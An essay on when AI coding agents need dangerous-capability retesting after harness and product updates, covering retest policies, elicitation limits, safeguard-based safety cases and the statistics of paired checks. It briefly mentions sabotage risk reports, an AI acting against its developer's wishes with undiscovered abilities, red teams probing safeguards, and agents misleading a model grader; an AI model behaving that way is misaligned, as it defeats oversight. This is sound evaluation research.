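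Anthropic has published its reports after releasing new models. On 10 February 2026, five days after launching Claude Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had promised such reports for models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, because it was having more trouble ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Claude Code also gained agent teams on the day Opus 4.6 launched, but Anthropic said it wrote the report because the model was stronger.

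Older models receive less attention, even though the products built on them keep improving. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2", and covers all the company's other models in a section of about a page. This makes sense if the stronger models pose most of the risk, but a page leaves little room to examine how months of harness updates have affected each older model.

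To show that a harness change alone had prompted a re-evaluation, a company would need to publish results from the same dangerous-capability test, run on the same weights before and after the change. None of the documents described here includes such results. Companies may still run these tests without publishing them. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires publication only for major deployments, so OpenAI could have tested Codex again after adding subagents, found no important change and not published the result.

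## Whether each update calls for a new test

Under most company rules, staff decide for themselves whether a product update is large enough to need a new test. They could follow any of five policies:

- Establish the inability claim again at every release.
- Test at fixed intervals and treat the product as unchanged in between.
- Test only after a material change.
- Test once, with a harness stronger than anything the company will ship soon.
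- Give up the inability claim and rely on safeguards.

A company will probably have to combine several of these, because each one fails in some common situation.

### Testing every release

A test measures one configuration, and every release creates a new one, so the simplest policy is to repeat the test after each release. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes something close to this as normal practice, in which an evaluation stays valid until the next update, when evaluators test again. But the article is mainly about updates to the weights. Although it correctly notes that an agent's memory leaves the weights unchanged, saved notes can still improve the agent's performance. Evaluators who waited for new weights before retesting would miss most of the changes to a coding agent.

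Almost every release probably restores or adds at least one capability, which weakens the objection that most updates are fixes and so don't call for a new test. In the sample of Claude Code's release notes, 70% of entries could not have affected a score, but an average of almost five entries per release restored or added a capability.

Cost is a better objection to testing every update. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each test scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios then needs 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. Testing six versions a week would cost $150,000 to $450,000. A leading AI company could afford this, but it could not repeat expert exercises like those behind Anthropic's CB-2 judgment for every version. Anthropic found that even testing every three months led its staff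 to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

Testing every release would also produce false alarms. If chance alone makes a harmless update look like an improvement 2.5% of the time, a company that ships 312 versions a year will get about eight false alarms.

Frequent tests may also seem pointless if skilled users don't need the product. They can build subagents themselves on the day a model comes out by using an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

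Novices, though, usually have to wait until the feature appears in the product. An update can also show that the original test underestimated the model. Suppose evaluators scored a model at 40 with the best harness they could build, and the shipped product later scores 52 with the same weights. Skilled users may have been able to reach 52 from the start, so the evaluators' claim about skilled attackers also needs review.

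### Testing at fixed intervals

Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. The developer picks a configuration at least as dangerous as current conditions, tests it with full elicitation effort, and relies on the result for a set period. It then repeats the process with any new harnesses and training methods. The red team can read the same published research that a lone attacker can, so it should keep up with that attacker from one round to the next.

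With testing on a fixed schedule, an important update can be in use for months before anyone tests it. If updates arrive at random times and the company tests every six months, the average wait is three months. The company then needs time to respond, so the safety margin has to cover the interval between tests plus the response time.

The method also depends on the model staying on the developer's servers. If a test of a hosted product finds a dangerous jump in capability, the company can switch off the new feature, go back to an earlier configuration or close the accounts of suspicious users. A copied harness is useless without the model, and the company can block requests to the model. These measures don't undo harm that has already happened, but they limit how long the danger lasts.

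A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, because anyone can copy the files, run them on their own computers and combine them with any later harness. A later test can still warn defenders, but the company can't withdraw the model. Redwood Research also doubts that a developer could assemble a red team to stand in for the entire machine learning research community. The developer of a hosted model can choose the date *T* (from the first section) until which a claim about the model has to hold. A claim about published weights has no such date, so the developer of an open model needs a much larger margin before release.

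### Testing only after material changes

Testing only material updates is close to what most existing rules require, and it puts testing effort where it is most likely to matter. But judging whether an update is material means predicting the result of a test that nobody has run. Staff would probably recognise the addition of subagents as material, but they might not recognise a bug fix that lets a resumed session compact its context again, even though it could determine whether the agent finishes a long task. Some changes also happen without a release, such as when notes build up in memory or a stranger publishes a skill.

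A company could remove some of the guesswork by deciding in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and then make the planned changes without further submissions.

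FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that contain AI and recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

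The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows changes that speed up detection, provided that accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the AI and makes image processing 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so it can release the new version without a new submission. It also wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but that change needs a new submission because the plan does not cover it.

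A plan for a coding agent could work in a similar way. It might allow up to 100 subagents and a context of up to a million tokens. It might also list the cyberattack exercises the company will run before shipping either change, and the highest score the company will accept without a full assessment. Anything outside the plan, such as control of the user's desktop, would need a full assessment regardless of the score. OpenAI has promised to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may fail, and that record could become a plan like this if the conditions were specific enough.

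The medical comparison is flawed in several ways. FDA plans must keep a device within its intended use, such as finding cancers in a certain group of patients. A general-purpose agent has no such boundary, and the uses that matter for a capability threshold are ones the developer forbids. The usual worry about a medical device is that a change will make it perform worse, but better performance is the danger for an inability claim, so the acceptance criteria must set upper limits. A plan that let a company improve its agent freely as long as quality did not fall would not address this danger.

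The FDA also advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes in the plan, while a coding agent can go through several hundred in a month. The FDA reviews the plan before it takes effect, and manufacturers generally need a new submission to change it. An AI company that wrote its own plan could change it whenever a limit became inconvenient, unless a law or an outside body prevented this.

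### Testing once with a stronger harness

A developer can avoid much retesting if its first test uses a harness better than any it expects to ship before the next model. The test would include features still in development, a larger token budget than customers get, and perhaps notes from weeks of practice on related tasks. Later updates would then only bring the product closer to a level evaluators have already tested. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had some of this protection, since the model did better in METR's harness than in OpenAI's.

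This probably uses testing effort most efficiently, but the developer has to check that the test harness still outperforms the shipped product. A harness that is better on average can be worse at particular tasks, as the mixed results for subagents show. If the product outperforms the test harness on even a few dangerous tasks, the developer can no longer treat the old result as an upper limit on the product's performance at those tasks.

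Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Success at a task shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything it can do. More training, a new harness or a new way of interacting with the model could turn the failure into a success. The model could also learn a missing skill from material in its context. They argue that even a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might reach the required level this way.

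In the main example, the model stayed the same and only its harness changed. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests how well models find and exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

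A gain of 66 points exceeds almost any safety margin, and it came on the kind of task that inability claims are about. But it shows only that the first test was poor, and an adequate test may still have been possible. Better evaluators might have built a harness like Naptime's before publishing the 5% figure. Barnett and Thiergart would presumably answer that the first evaluators could not have known how far they were from the model's limit.

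Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or the ability to train the model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle against amateurs, as long as nobody steals the weights, but they consider current evaluations far from good enough. The exception does not cover an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered.

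The practical disagreement is about how much a failed attempt to elicit a capability should count as evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that some novice could get a model past a threshold, and its red team tries and fails. If a red team of this quality would succeed 70% of the time when success is possible, the failure lowers the chance from 20% to about 7%. If it would succeed only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%.

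A negative result can be good evidence without being proof, but its value depends on a success rate that developers rarely know. They could estimate this rate by recording how often later harnesses exceed earlier test results. A team whose results had held up through twenty product updates would deserve some trust, unlike one whose results failed after three. Developers can collect this record only if they keep testing after release.

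### Relying on safeguards instead

Once a model is known to be dangerous without safeguards, the developer needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives one for an AI assistant that could give novices real help in causing harm. A red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, which include refusal training, classifiers and account bans, and the developer measures how long this takes. The developer then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long, how many of them would succeed, and how much harm the assistant would add compared with a world without it.

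A harness update still matters to this argument, because the calculation depends partly on how dangerous the assistant would be without safeguards. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts, the safeguards stop 95% of them, and each of the remaining 50 has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. The expected number of successful attacks is one. If new subagents double that chance, the expected number rises to two, even though the safeguards still stop 95% of attempts.

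The argument also contains an inability claim, because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant can cause the kind of harm in question only by helping novices in one particular way. An update that lets the assistant act for hours without supervision, or makes it useful to experts, could undermine that assumption. The developer also has to check that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those around the shipped product. For example, a new connector might bring in text that the classifiers do not read.

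Clymer and colleagues expect testing to continue after release, with the red team still looking for weaknesses and watching social media and black markets for new methods. The developer must act before the estimated risk crosses its limit. Clymer and colleagues assume it can do this within a month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real response time. The estimate therefore has to hold for a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

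Companies that switch to safeguards therefore still have to retest, possibly more often. But they gain some protection against unexpected capabilities that the harness gives the model, because a good classifier can block an attack even if nobody knew the model was capable of it.

### A procedure for product updates

A company can combine these policies by checking many updates cheaply and saving full tests for the few that need them. One workable procedure has five steps:

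1. Before release, classify the update by whether it could affect what the agent achieves. Display and billing changes go straight through. New tools, larger budgets, memory, subagents, fewer requests for approval and repairs to any of these get a check. So do changes to server settings, even when the company publishes no new version.
2. Run a small, fixed set of dangerous-capability tasks on the new version, without safeguards that would refuse the tasks or pass them to another model.
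3. Compare the results with those of the configuration behind the inability claim.
4. Start full testing if the score has clearly risen, or if the remaining uncertainty is too large for the safety margin.
5. Record the exact configuration, whatever the result.

The company should also run full tests every few months, even if no particular update has triggered them. These can catch improvements from published skills and outside harnesses, which the first step would miss. An update that opens a new route to harm, such as ordering materials from a supplier, needs new tasks because the fixed set would not measure that route.

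The fixed set should include tasks that the model almost completes, since an update is most likely to change the results on these. Some tasks that it never completes are also useful, because a success would show that the update had removed an absolute barrier. The people who build the harness should not see the tasks, because they might tune the product to them, and a higher score would then no longer reflect what the product can do on other tasks.

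The record for step five has to be much more detailed than a version number. It should include:

- the model's weights, effort level and sampling settings
- the version of the client, its prompts, and the feature flags and routing rules on the server
- the tools, connectors, skills and saved memories available to the agent
- the context limit, compaction settings and number of subagents
- the token budget, time limit and number of attempts
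- the versions of the tasks and of the grading system

The grading system belongs on the list because companies often use another model to grade an agent's work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that such a grader's errors can vary with the version of the agent, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions both succeed 40% of the time, but the grader wrongly accepts 5% of the old version's failures and 12% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version describes its work more persuasively. The old version would score 43% and the new one about 47%. Tasks with an automatic check, such as retrieving a hidden string, avoid this problem.

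### How small a rise the check can detect

A small test can miss a real change by chance. Suppose an update raises an agent's true success rate from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 390 independent runs of each version. Bhardwaj's figure of 100 runs is lower mainly because it is for an agent with a known success rate of around 90%, where results vary less.

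Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a difference. If each version gets a different selection, one may score higher just because its tasks were easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two scores task by task, which removes this source of error. Pairing the scores this way helps more when the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both versions. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the comparison if the two versions' scores vary equally, have a correlation of 0.5 and contain no randomness from run to run.

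For tasks with only two outcomes, pass or fail, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which the result changed. Suppose a company runs both versions on 155 tasks. The new version passes 24 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed. If the update had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The score has risen by about 10 points, and the company should start full testing.

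The next table shows how many runs each version needs when the old version succeeds 40% of the time. The last column assumes that 5% of all tasks go from pass to fail, and that enough others go from fail to pass to produce the gain.

| True gain (points) | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97 | 56 |
| 10 | 390 | 155 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 470 |
| 2 | 9,500 | 2,350 |
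| 1 | 37,800 | 8,600 |

Formulas like these seem to work on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the sample sizes needed to tell apart the models in each of three pairs, where scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points. In repeated samples of those sizes, the test detected the difference 79.6% to 82.7% of the time, close to the target of 80%.

But pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by less when the agent is less consistent. If 15% of tasks went from pass to fail by chance, instead of 5%, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 310 paired tasks. Running each task several times helps. In an example where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, Miller calculates that two runs per task reduce the variance of a score by a third and four runs halve it. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice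 of tasks remains.

A very small test can miss a real improvement most of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates this for a comparison on 60 tasks, in the favourable case where the new version still passes every task the old one passed. At least six tasks must change from fail to pass for the result to be significant, because five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If an update truly improved 5% of tasks, the test would show six or more changes only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement reliably would take 157 tasks.

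Long tests can be noisy too. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study on ARC-AGI-3, the total score of an unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points across runs. If a company ran such a test once before an update and once after, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 11 points. The company would need about ten complete runs of each version to detect a 5-point gain. In the study, evaluating every harness one more time would have cost $16,130.

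Checking an update can be inexpensive. AISI's long cyber attempts cost an average of $10 each, so running 155 tasks once on each of two versions would cost about $3,100. Bhardwaj suggests stopping early once the evidence is clear in either direction, which cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. Those runs cost only about 3 cents each, so the saving may differ for long, difficult tasks. He also proposes analysing recordings of earlier runs, which costs almost nothing, but old recordings cannot show what an agent would do with a tool it did not yet have.

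Bhardwaj's tests can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, which is valuable for an inability claim because a check that finds no significant rise does not establish that there was none. With equal scores on 155 paired tasks, the true gain could still be as high as 5 points if the agent is as consistent as the table assumes. The company should use the upper end of the range in its margin rule, not the measured gain. If the upper end is too high, the company needs more runs or a full test, even though the check found no improvement.

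### Comparing with the version originally tested

Small gains can accumulate without any single check revealing them. If a model scores 40% on a test with a threshold of 60%, twenty product updates that each add one point would bring the product to the threshold.

If the company runs each version 390 times and compares it with the version just before, a one-point gain shows up as a significant rise only about 5% of the time, so there is a 38% chance that all twenty updates pass without an alarm. An alarm is also unlikely to help much, because repeating the check would show no significant rise about 95% of the time, and staff would reasonably conclude that the first result was a false alarm.

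Comparing each version with the one originally tested solves most of this problem. After ten updates, the difference is 10 points, and the same 390 runs have an 80% chance of detecting it. After twenty, detection is almost certain. The FDA takes a similar approach to change control plans, which should compare each modification with the unmodified device and consider the cumulative effect of all modifications. When another manufacturer wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with an authorised plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the authorised device as it was before any planned changes.

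This method also reduces the number of runs needed for each new version. If the company runs the original configuration several thousand times at the start, it can detect a 10-point gain in a new version with about 200 independent runs instead of 390. The company should still rerun the original occasionally, because websites, connected services and graders change. That requires restoring the old server settings, which is another reason to save them.

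Comparing each version with the previous one still helps engineers find which update caused a rise. If the total gain has reached 10 points, they can test the intermediate versions, starting with those that added tools or larger budgets. They can then return a hosted product to its last acceptable configuration while the full test runs.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

The results of these checks should go into the written argument that the product is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern for making this argument about systems that keep changing, including those that gain new harnesses and tools. After each update, the developer has to support the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The evidence includes a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with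 an earlier version, safety measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the release.

The comparison in this pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation" relative to the prior version or another system. A developer who always chose the prior version could miss a series of small changes, and one who ran very few tests would almost never find a significant difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues require the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any difference is smaller than a fixed amount. This stricter standard would suit inability claims better, because running too few tests would count against the developer. Their case study, on an AI system that helps a government assess tenders, applies a different pattern, so it does not show how well the pattern for changing systems works in practice.

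*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses a similar problem in aviation. It links safety measurements directly to parts of a safety case and uses them to revise the case's risk estimates, with an autonomously taxiing aircraft as the example. It also proposes a formal way to check that the measurements and the safety case remain consistent.

In Goemans and colleagues' cyber safety case, a company could link the score on the fixed tasks to the claim that evaluators had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. If a new version of the coding agent scored well above the original configuration, that claim would lose its support as soon as the company ran the check. The company would then have to find new support for the claim or stop using the inability argument.
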